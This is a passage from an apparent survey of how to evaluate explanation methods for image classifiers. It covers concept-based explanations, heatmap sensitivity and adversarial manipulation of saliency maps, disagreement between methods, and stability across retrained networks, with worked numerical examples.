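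For the five bedrooms, someone could ask what share of the explanations include a lamp, and the answer would be 40%. In a real example, the question was which objects appear with a sculpture in living rooms. A wall appeared in 12 of the 15 relevant images and a sofa in 9.

Vasu and Mangannavar measured how often the query returned the correct result. The main version was right for 95.2% of 500 new questions that followed the templates, compared with 74.4% for a program that uses fixed text patterns. The main version was right for 79.6% of questions with spelling mistakes. In a harder test of 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or of a kind that wasn't in the training data, only 35% of the results were correct. For informal questions, such as ones beginning "yo how many", only 12% were correct.

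In that harder test, 99.3% of the queries still ran without an error. When GLARE couldn't handle a type of question, it usually ran the closest query it supported. Vasu and Mangannavar regard this as graceful degradation, but an error message might serve the user better than a fluent answer to a different question. All of these tests concerned query accuracy and none involved users, so the paper's conclusion that GLARE makes explanations more accessible remains untested.

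### Counting sufficient and necessary concepts

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) count two kinds of concept sets across images. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that keeps the label the same when every other concept is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set that changes the label when erased. The new label can be any label, so "contrastive" here doesn't refer to a comparison with a particular label, as in "why husky and not shih-tzu?"

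For the five bedrooms, the two kinds look like this:

| Photographs | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {bed} | {bed} |
| 2 | {lamp, curtain} | {lamp} and {curtain} |

In the last two photographs, erasing either the lamp or the curtain is enough to change the label, so each photograph has two contrastive explanations, {lamp} and {curtain}. The totals are three for {bed}, two for {lamp} and two for {curtain}. If a sixth photograph had both {bed} and {lamp, curtain} as abductive explanations, changing its label would require erasing the bed and either the lamp or the curtain. Its contrastive explanations would therefore be {bed, lamp} and {bed, curtain}. In general, a contrastive set must include at least one object from every abductive set, and one of the paper's algorithms uses this rule to find both kinds together.

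Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the network's activations, so nobody needs to outline objects in the pictures. To get a vector for "forest", they average CLIP's vectors for several captions about forests. They also learn a linear map between CLIP's vectors and the classifier's features. They can then erase a concept by removing its direction from those features.

Concepts interfere with each other when their vectors aren't at right angles. For example, if a picture has features (2, 3), erasing a concept with the vector (1, 0) leaves (0, 3). This unintentionally weakens a second concept with the vector (0.6, 0.8), whose strength, measured as the cosine between its vector and the features, drops from almost 1 to 0.8. Canizales and colleagues compare three erasure methods and acknowledge that, in practice, these can alter other concepts.

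Checking that a set is sufficient can also take a lot of computation. Strictly, {bed} is sufficient only if the label stays the same for every combination of the other concepts. With a vocabulary of 20 concepts, that means 2^19 = 524,288 combinations. Canizales and colleagues assume that if the model gives the original label with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change that label, so the check takes a single run with everything except the bed erased. The assumption would fail if the bed alone gave "bedroom" but the bed and a minibar gave "hotel room". They report evidence that supports the assumption for their models.

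The experiments tested three classifiers on everyday photographs and satellite images. A few short sets accounted for most images in a group with the same behaviour, and also applied to new images. Some sets refer to the background. For certain correctly labelled pictures, "harbour" was enough for the label "ship" and "forest" was enough for "deer".

Other sets are harder to interpret. One contrastive explanation for "deer" combined "rack", presumably meaning antlers, with a negative amount of "industrial", which means that the picture's features point away from that concept. It isn't obvious how a reader should understand a "deer" classification that depends partly on the picture not looking industrial.

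## Do similar images get similar explanations?

A count of heatmaps that highlight snow means little if an invisible change to a photograph could make its heatmap highlight a face instead. The simplest check is to keep the network and the explanation method fixed, change the picture very slightly and compare the two heatmaps. If the label and scores stay the same, most people would expect the heatmap to stay the same too.

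### How far a map moves

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a measure called max-sensitivity. It is the largest change in the map when the picture x moves to any other picture y within a small radius r:

max-sensitivity = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖map(y) − map(x)‖

The double bars stand for the size of a difference over all pixels. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over randomly drawn pictures y. Lower values of either measure mean more stable maps. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, includes both measures.

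The toy classifier that needs only one eye shows how the two measures differ. Its score rises from 0 to 1 as the first eye appears and then stays flat, so if x is the amount of eye visible, the gradient is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. At x = 1.05 with r = 0.1, the max-sensitivity of the gradient map is 1, because the range from 0.95 to 1.15 extends below x = 1. The average sensitivity is 0.25, because only a quarter of the range lies below 1. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives the eye an attribution equal to the score, which changes by at most 0.05 in this range.

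Software can't try every picture within the radius, so it usually draws some at random and keeps the largest change it finds, which can be far below the true maximum. Suppose the change in a map depends on a sum over all 150,528 input numbers, each weighted by 1 or −1. If every number moves by one unit in the worst direction, the sum moves by 150,528. If the directions are random, most of the movements cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 388, the square root of 150,528. A sampled max-sensitivity therefore describes the effect of ordinary noise much better than the effect of deliberate tampering.

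Comparing methods also requires putting their maps on a common scale. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that different methods produce scores with different ranges. Multiplying a whole map by ten makes its max-sensitivity ten times larger, although the heatmap on the screen looks the same.

Recent measurements show that stability depends on the network as well as the method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, most of them transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives were not very robust on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Attention rollout was consistently stable but poor at locating the object. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) replaces sampling with a guarantee for individual pixels that holds for every change to the picture within a given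 radius. On five networks, including a vision transformer, relevance propagation and RISE had the highest shares of guaranteed pixels, while gradient methods did badly.

### New map, same label

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, presented at a conference in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou took 512 ImageNet images that a small convolutional network labelled correctly. They made heatmaps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, then changed each colour value in the images by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale.

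After random changes of this size, on average fewer than 30% of a map's 1,000 brightest pixels were still among its brightest 1,000. This figure overstates the change, because a map that shifted sideways by one pixel could lose much of its overlap while looking the same to a person. Two unrelated maps would share only about 2% of these pixels, since 1,000 pixels are about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random changes left the overall shape of the maps much as it was. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust individual pixels in a heatmap, but a weak reason to distrust the region it highlights.

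Their deliberate attacks did move the region. Software changed the picture in 300 small steps, each in whichever direction altered the map most, and kept only versions with the original label. One attack pushed the map's centre of mass as far as possible from where it started. Another moved the bright area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

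Explanations by training example were also fragile. For a network that told roses from sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images, on average, stayed in the top five after a one-step attack. In one case, the influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, while the network's confidence that the image showed a sunflower increased.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Their program searched for a picture x′ that minimised

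‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ × ‖scores(x′) − scores(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the network's outputs close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between the two. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the heatmap of a cat photograph. In another, the map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated". The attack worked on six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation, each tested on 100 ImageNet pictures. No label changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

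Both kinds of attack use the network's gradients and many steps of computation, so they are little evidence of how explanations behave on ordinary photographs. They matter more when the person supplying the picture has a reason to mislead. For example, a company that has to show an auditor why its classifier made a decision could, in principle, supply a picture altered to produce a reasonable-looking heatmap.

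### Why the gradient turns so quickly

Suppose a classifier measures the evidence from a husky's ears, a, and from its muzzle, b, and uses whichever is larger as the husky score:

f(a, b) = max(a, b)

Take two nearly identical pictures, one with a = 1.01 and b = 1.00, the other with these values swapped. Both score 1.01. The explanations (ears first, muzzle second) are:

| Method | First picture | Second picture |
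|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1.01 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Shapley scores from zero | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

The gradient map reverses completely. The Integrated Gradients map does too, because the input that is larger at the end of the line from the reference is larger all along it. Shapley scores barely change, because they also include what each input contributes when the other is missing. This may help explain why RISE, which hides large parts of the picture, did well in the certified comparison.

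Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the pictures with a given score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. In a network with ReLUs, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. Moving along the surface across an edge leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient abruptly changes direction.

For a smoothed network without sharp edges, they proved a limit on how much the direction of the gradient can change:

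change in direction ≤ greatest curvature × distance along the surface

The distance matters because two points on a heavily folded surface can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Two pictures that look the same may therefore have very different gradients, even where the curvature is moderate.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that having more inputs makes the problem worse. Changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up across 150,528 numbers if they all push the gradient the same way. As this account predicts, their attacks were less effective on CIFAR-10, whose small pictures have only 3,072 numbers each. They also found that in deep networks the direction that changes the map fastest can be at right angles to the one that changes the score fastest, which is why an attacker can change the map without changing the score.

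### A change that cancels out

Edits to a photograph always change the network's calculations a little. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, devised a test that avoids this. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which only shifts the scale, much like switching a thermometer from Celsius to kelvins. To compensate, they made a second network with adjusted constants in its first layer. It has the same weights as the first network and gives the same output for every digit.

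Suppose a unit has a weight of 2 and no constant. A white pixel has a value of 1, so the unit gives 2 × 1 = 2. After the shift, the pixel is 0 and the constant is 2, so the unit still gives 2. The gradient is 2 in both versions, so it passes the test. The gradient multiplied by the pixel value drops from 2 to 0 for a white pixel and from 0 to −2 for a black one, which moves the credit from the pen stroke to the background.

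Relevance propagation failed in the same way. So did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference, because zero means black in the first version and white in the second, but it passed when the reference was the darkest pixel value. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method whose maps it averaged.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, again with compensating constants. The darkest-pixel reference now failed too, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. Integrated Gradients would still pass if the user added the same pattern to the reference, because the difference between picture and reference would not change. The test is best read as a reason to specify the reference by what it shows, such as a black image, rather than by a number whose meaning depends on how the software encodes colours.

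### Pictures of the same class

Two photographs of different cardinals have almost no pixels in common, so their heatmaps cannot be compared pixel by pixel. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) had people compare the heatmaps. Each question showed five correctly labelled pictures of one bird species with their heatmaps, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the maps marked the same parts of the bird. Each survey had about 20 to 25 participants, who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

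FullGrad, which combines gradients from the input and every convolutional layer, averaged 4.51. Integrated Gradients averaged 3.82, the plain gradient 3.79 and Grad-CAM 3.22, the lowest of the nine methods.

FullGrad did less well in a second experiment. People saw a photograph of an animal and one method's heatmaps for the network's four most likely classes, and had to pick the heatmap for the correct class. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, the best result, and 23.7% of the time with FullGrad. FullGrad might neatly outline the whole animal whatever the class, which would explain both of its results. This is only a plausible reading, because the two experiments used different networks and pictures.

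Ratings like these also depend on the assumption that all images of a species should get the same explanation. The network in the Oregon State work on woodpeckers used different areas for males and females, so accurate maps of both would get a lower consistency rating.

Concepts are easier to test, because a concept is supposed to mark the same thing wherever it occurs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, whose classifier computes its scores from sparse-autoencoder concepts, proposed the C² score to measure this without human labels. It relies on DINOv2, an independent vision model that gives similar features to matching parts of different pictures. For each picture, software averages DINOv2's features over the area that the concept marks, which produces one list of numbers, e. It then compares these lists between pictures:

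consistency = sum over pairs I ≠ J of s(I) × s(J) × cos(e(I), e(J))

Here s(I) is the concept's strength in picture I, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1. The C² score is the average consistency of all the concepts minus the consistency of a "random" concept that marks arbitrary areas.

The subtraction has a large effect on methods that find concepts one class at a time. Random areas in pictures from all of ImageNet have a consistency of 0.0005, but random areas in pictures of a single class have 0.40 because those pictures resemble each other. So a concept from a single-class method needs a raw consistency of 0.77 to get the same C² score as a shared concept with 0.37.

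In the last block of a ResNet-50, the average C² score was 0.37 for the autoencoder's concepts and 0.09 for the network's own channels. The autoencoder's concepts were also more consistent than those from CRAFT. For each of 38 volunteers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the score with the person's ratings of how interpretable a set of concepts was. The correlation was positive for all 38 and above 0.7 for 20 of them, but interpretability isn't quite the same as consistency. The score also covers only the pictures in which a concept is strongest, usually the top 5%, so a concept could score well and still mark many different things when it is weaker. Any weaknesses in DINOv2 also affect the score.

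### Two classes in one picture

A photograph's map for "husky" ought to differ from its map for "snowmobile". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE*. For each correctly labelled picture, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the runner-up, then measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed on a given network if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

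With ImageNet pictures, Grad-CAM passed on only one of four convolutional networks, DenseNet-201. When Williamson and colleagues switched from that network's last convolution to the normalisation layer just after it, Grad-CAM failed there too, as did three related methods. Score-CAM passed on every network except VGG-19.

Their own method changes the weights in Grad-CAM. It looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes from the target's gradient whatever points in the same direction:

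new gradient = g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) × c

where g is the target's gradient and c is the average for the confused classes. If g is (3, 1) and c is (2, 0), the new gradient is (0, 1). The first channel, perhaps a general response to dogs, drops out even though it contributed most to the husky score. CASE passed the test on all four networks.

The 50% threshold is lenient, since unrelated maps would overlap by about 5%. But a failure doesn't show that a method ignores the class. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so the brightest 5% of a Grad-CAM map is only about two and a half cells, and two maps can overlap heavily just because both peak in the same cell. The runner-up is also often a similar class. If a photograph is probably a husky and possibly a malamute, the dog's face supports both labels, so accurate maps for the two should overlap. Requiring different maps makes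 much more sense for a contrastive question such as "why husky rather than malamute?", which is the kind CASE is meant to answer.

Removing shared evidence can make an explanation worse at showing what the score depends on. On VGG-19, covering the brightest 5% lowered the network's confidence by 0.132 with CASE, 0.147 with Score-CAM and 0.154 with another relative of Grad-CAM. On the other three networks, none of the older methods did significantly better than CASE.

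### Smoother maps, smoother networks

The geometry suggests a remedy, which is to round off the sharp edges. Dombrowski and colleagues do this by replacing each ReLU, for the explanation only, with a softened version:

softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βx))

Softplus with a large β is almost a ReLU, and lowering β makes the curve gentler. The maximum of a and b equals b + max(0, a − b), so the same replacement works in the ears-and-muzzle example. With β = 1, the gradient for the ears is 0.5025 in the first picture and 0.4975 in the second, instead of 1 and 0. The smoothed maps of real pictures were much harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted them directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes, compared with one for softplus.

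However, the smoothed map explains a somewhat different function. With β = 1, the softened classifier gives both pictures a score of 1.70 instead of 1.01. Whether that makes the explanation less faithful depends on what it should predict. Yeh and colleagues measured how well a map predicts the change in score after sizeable changes to the picture. Moderate smoothing often improved these predictions and also lowered sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey observe that the conflict is between accuracy at one picture and average accuracy across nearby pictures.

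Researchers can also change how the network is trained instead of changing the explanation method. In adversarial training, software finds the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered picture. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combined this with a layer that slightly blurs the early feature maps. Adversarial training made gradient maps more stable under random noise, and the blurring layer improved them further.

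Adversarial training gave worse results on another measure, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores. The measure is high when the map changes but the scores hardly do. On ten ImageNet classes, it rose from 2.74 with ordinary training to 2.88 with adversarial training, and fell back to 2.77 with blurring. Part of the rise may come from the denominator, because adversarial training makes the scores steadier. If the scores change half as much while the map changes as before, the measure doubles.

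Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The images were small and showed clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification.

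| Training | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, objects | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When the students compared the maps side by side, 58% found those from the third network the most comprehensible. But they trusted the most accurate network least, by a full point on a five-point scale. They rated maps without having to predict anything, so the study doesn't show whether the cleaner maps taught them more about the network. Sensitivity scores also don't track human performance in the way one might expect. On the ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell far more, from 96.3% to 66.6%.

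*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers so that their explanation maps stay consistent when an image is flipped horizontally. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the paper's stability score for the base vision transformer rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell slightly.

### When a map should change

A map that highlights the same circle in the middle of every photograph has a max-sensitivity of zero, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant explanation is the best possible by their measure. They therefore recommend lowering sensitivity only if the map predicts the score at least as well as before. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) also treats low sensitivity as one of several desirable properties, along with faithfulness.

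Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility their attacks exposed to the network rather than the explanation methods. A gradient map describes how tiny changes to a given picture affect the score, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack.

That defence works for someone who wants to know about tiny changes, but it's less convincing for someone who wants to know which part of the dog the label depends on. In the ears-and-muzzle example, covering the ears lowers the score by 0.01 in the first picture and not at all in the second. The answer to this person's question hardly changes between the pictures, but the gradient map reverses.

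In other cases the reversal would be right, as when an invisible edit switches a network from relying on the ears to relying on the snow. Even if the husky score is 1 for both pictures, covering the ears lowers it to 0 before the edit and doesn't change it afterward. Max-sensitivity can't distinguish this case from the previous one because it measures only how far the map moved, and dividing by the change in the scores doesn't help when the scores are constant. Distinguishing them requires covering the same parts of both pictures and checking whether the effects changed along with the map.

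## Do explanations change with the method or the trained model?

The heatmap for the same photograph of the husky can change because someone used another method, chose another setting or retrained the network. Retraining gives the classifier new weights, so a different heatmap may be correct. If the map changes because the explanation software used a new random seed, the change has nothing to do with the classifier.

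### Two methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this difficulty in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, on records of criminal defendants and loan applicants, news articles and ImageNet photographs. Most of their measures look at the top few features of each explanation and ask whether these are the same, in the same order and with the same sign. Suppose two methods score five regions of a photograph:

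| Region | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Muzzle | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Snow | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Fur | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both methods have the same top three regions when ranked by size, so their feature agreement is 3/3. Only the snow has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. The ears and muzzle have matching signs, so sign agreement is 2/3. No top region matches in both position and sign, so the strictest measure is 0. The rank correlation over all five regions, ignoring signs, is 0.9. We cannot tell from these numbers which method is right, and both can be wrong even when they agree.

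According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation in the study was below 0.5. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) cite the same study's finding that 84% of practitioners had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The practitioners had no standard way to resolve the conflicts and relied on rules of thumb.

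Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this disagreement is expected, because the methods compute different quantities. For the toy classifier that needs only one visible eye, for example, the gradient of 0 and the Shapley score of 0.5 for each eye are both correct. In their view, we can learn about the classifier from a disagreement only to the extent that the two methods use the same reference input, path and way of hiding regions.

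They suggest a sequence of checks. The user first makes sure that both methods explain the same output, such as the husky score rather than its probability, over the same regions. The user then compares the methods' reference inputs and how they treat hidden regions. Next, the user estimates each method's sampling error by comparing its map with one from a longer run, and reports a real disagreement only if the two methods' maps still differ after these checks. Even the first check takes some work with images. A Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50 has 49 cells, while an Integrated Gradients map has 50,176 pixels, so the user has to combine the pixel scores within each cell before comparing the maps. Grad-CAM also drops negative values, which the Integrated Gradients map may keep.

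The checks leave out the path, although the principle behind them includes it. In the earlier example of the smaller of two inputs, Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores divide the credit differently, even with the same output and reference and no sampling error. This looks like a real disagreement under the checks, but under the principle it only reflects the choice of method. If the principle is applied strictly, almost no difference counts as a real disagreement, because two methods that share every choice are practically the same.

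Explanation methods can produce different heatmaps without contradicting each other, because they measure different things. But this doesn't help someone with two different heatmaps work out what the classifier relied on. They first have to decide whether they are asking about the effect of tiny changes, the effect of removing one region, or the average effect of a region in many combinations.

### Settings within one method

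The reference input can reverse an explanation even for the simplest classifier. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each pixel's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the reference:

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Contribution, black reference | Contribution, mid-grey reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
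| Q | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

P is the most important evidence for the class with the black reference, but evidence against it with the grey one. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero reference to an average reference changed the sign of most features' scores. They count this as a fault only if the user hides the choice of reference or presents the result as the only correct one.

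The usual test for comparing the two maps blanks out pixels, so it also requires choosing a fill. Painting P black lowers the score by 0.8, while painting it grey raises the score by 0.2, so a test that uses black favours the map with the black reference. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports that even with a simple linear model, which explanation method scores best depends on which of the common fills is used.

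Explanations from methods that hide regions also depend on the size and shape of those regions. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) studied a network that marks flooded areas in radar images. They covered parts of each image with squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, or with superpixels that followed the outlines in the image, and tried five kinds of fill. Larger patches got larger scores because they removed more of the image. A narrow river branch could get different scores from a large square that also covered its banks and a superpixel that followed the river. If the river adds 0.3 to the output and the banks subtract 0.2, a square over both might score 0.1, and the two effects could not be recovered from that score alone.

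Filling a patch with the darkest value also made it look like water, which is dark in radar images, instead of removing information. The network labels every pixel rather than the whole image, so the sizes of these effects may differ for classifiers. The same problem can still occur with classifiers, since a grey square in a photograph can also resemble something the network has learned to recognise. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite Pihlgren and Främling (2025), who varied the steps of a RISE-like method and found that the choice of regions and samples could affect the explanation more than the formula that turned the outputs into scores.

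Methods that draw random samples can also give a different map on every run. In the one-eye example, RISE's exact scores are 1 for an eye and 0.75 for the snow. With only 20 random masks, the snow would still score higher than a given eye in about one run in eight. With 100 masks this would happen in one or two runs in a hundred, and with 500 practically never. Real photographs have more regions and smaller differences between their scores, so they need far more masks. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the number of samples, the random seed and the remaining uncertainty. Rerunning the software with another seed is an easy check, because any difference between the maps must come from the sampling.

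### Retraining the same network

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested whether explanations survive a change in the training data. They split the data into five equal parts and trained five networks, each without one of the parts. Every picture is therefore new to one network and familiar to the other four. They compared the newcomer's map of the picture with each of the other four maps, using the distance

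distance = 1 − |rank correlation of the two maps|

They never compared two networks that had both trained on the picture, because those might give similar maps just by having memorised it.

Mean Generalizability, or MeGe, uses only the comparisons in which both networks labelled the picture correctly:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance)

Identical maps score 1. Relative Consistency, or ReCo, also uses the comparisons in which exactly one of the two networks was right. Here Fel and colleagues want the maps to differ, on the grounds that the same explanation cannot account for two different outcomes. They ignore comparisons in which both networks were wrong. ReCo looks for a threshold t that separates the two groups of distances:

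ReCo = max over t of [A(t) + B(t) − 1]

A(t) is the share of distances up to t that come from pairs where both networks were right. B(t) is the share of distances above t that come from pairs where only one network was right.

Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 when both networks are right, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 when only one is. The average for the first group is 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3 = 0.77. For ReCo, we try each distance as the threshold, except the largest, which has nothing above it:

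| t | A(t) | B(t) | A(t) + B(t) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1/1 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 4/5 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 4/6 | 1/1 | 0.67 |

ReCo is the highest value, 0.80. A method that highlights the same off-centre circle in every picture would get a perfect MeGe, because its maps never change. ReCo is meant to detect such a method, since no threshold can separate distances that are all zero.

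Both formulas have oddities. The distance uses the absolute value of the correlation, so a map and its exact reverse count as identical. ReCo, as printed, can also depend on a single comparison. If 10 of 100 distances come from pairs where only one network was right, and one of those 10 is the largest of all, ReCo is at least 90/99, or about 0.91, however the other 99 distances are ordered. MeGe should never fall below 0.5, because the distance is never more than 1, yet some published scores do. The experiments must have scaled something differently, so the scores are safer to use as a ranking than as absolute values.

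Fel and colleagues report that, for ResNet-50 networks on 50 ImageNet classes, RISE had the highest ReCo, at 0.59, compared with 0.35 for Grad-CAM and 0.02 for SmoothGrad. RISE also had a higher MeGe than Grad-CAM, 0.66 against 0.34. RISE used 4,000 masks per picture, so sampling noise probably had little effect. Fel and colleagues caution that methods that multiply by the pixel values, such as Integrated Gradients, get an inflated MeGe because the picture itself makes their maps alike.

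The choice of network made an even larger difference. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does:

| Method | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
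| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

Accuracy was similar, at about 78%. But the 1-Lipschitz networks were also much shallower than the ResNet-18, so the limit on the output may not account for the whole improvement.

ReCo makes the debatable assumption that networks that classify an image differently should also have different heatmaps. One network may classify a dog as a husky and another may classify it as a malamute, both based on its face. Accurate heatmaps for the two would be nearly the same, because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the network uses it. Fel and colleagues themselves point out that decisions can depend on the same pixels but on different visual features.

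Elangovan and Ting studied how explanation maps change as a network continues to train. They trained three networks on chest X-rays, at first adjusting only the last part of each network and later the deeper layers as well. They then compared each network's maps before and after the second phase, using 2,430 images that all three networks had labelled correctly both times. They made the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM: LayerCAM, which weights each position by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++, which weights whole channels using higher-order gradients. They measured the overlap between maps as the area highlighted both times divided by the area highlighted at least once.

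| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and method, so testing one method is not enough to call a network's explanations stable. Their table also shows that the measure of stability can change the ranking even more than the method does. With both methods, ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation. Some of the change in the explanations may reflect real changes in the networks, which were still improving between the two measurements.

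### Different architectures

The differences can be larger between networks of different designs. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) examined whether heatmaps can reveal what people look at when they judge whether an image seems authentic. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated, and six networks already trained on other tasks. They gave each network a small add-on that learned to predict the average rating, and trained ten versions of each add-on with different random starts and different divisions of the images.

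The best networks' predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the ratings. Noise in the ratings limits any network to about 0.82. Maps from different versions of the same architecture agreed well, with average correlations between two versions of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Agreement between architectures was much weaker, low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. For a method that covers small squares of the image, it was close to zero, except between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, where it was 0.35.

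The contrast is less clear than these figures suggest. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the main part of each network frozen, so all ten versions worked from identical feature maps. The high agreement within architectures shows that the add-ons learned to use those features in similar ways, but not what would happen if someone retrained the whole network, as Fel and colleagues did. LIME's linear formulas also fitted the networks only moderately well. The weak agreement between architectures is harder to attribute to random variation, at least for Grad-CAM, because Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each architecture before comparing them, which should have removed much of that variation.

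In one case, Re Depaolini and Hasson could also show why the maps differed. People tend to rate sharp, well-made images as more authentic, so a network can predict authenticity fairly well from image quality alone. After the researchers removed the part of the ratings that quality could explain, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other networks, as would be expected if the VGG networks relied on different information.

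Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, which suggests that the architectures picked up partly different information. Predictions were not significantly more accurate for images whose maps agreed closely within an architecture.

In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) made explanation maps for more than 80 networks and combined them by voting. The combined map tended to match the object's outline, and networks whose own maps were closer to the combined map tended to be more accurate. The researchers took this as a sign that good classifiers rely on a common set of features.

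The two findings can both be true. The evidence in a photograph of a bird is in an obvious place, whereas an impression of authenticity may come from lighting, texture or the whole scene, so networks can differ more in what they use. But agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it may appear, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut. If most of them use snow to recognise huskies, the consensus map will highlight snow. Averaging can also produce a map that describes none of the networks. If six networks rely only on the ears and four only on the snow, the average map gives the ears 0.6 and the snow 0.4.

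### When maps should differ

Suppose every husky in the training photographs shows both its ears and its muzzle, and no other dog in them has ears or a muzzle like a husky's. One network learns to recognise the ears and another the muzzle. They give the same label to every photograph, but their heatmaps don't overlap. Both heatmaps are correct, since covering the ears makes the first network's husky score collapse but doesn't change the second's.

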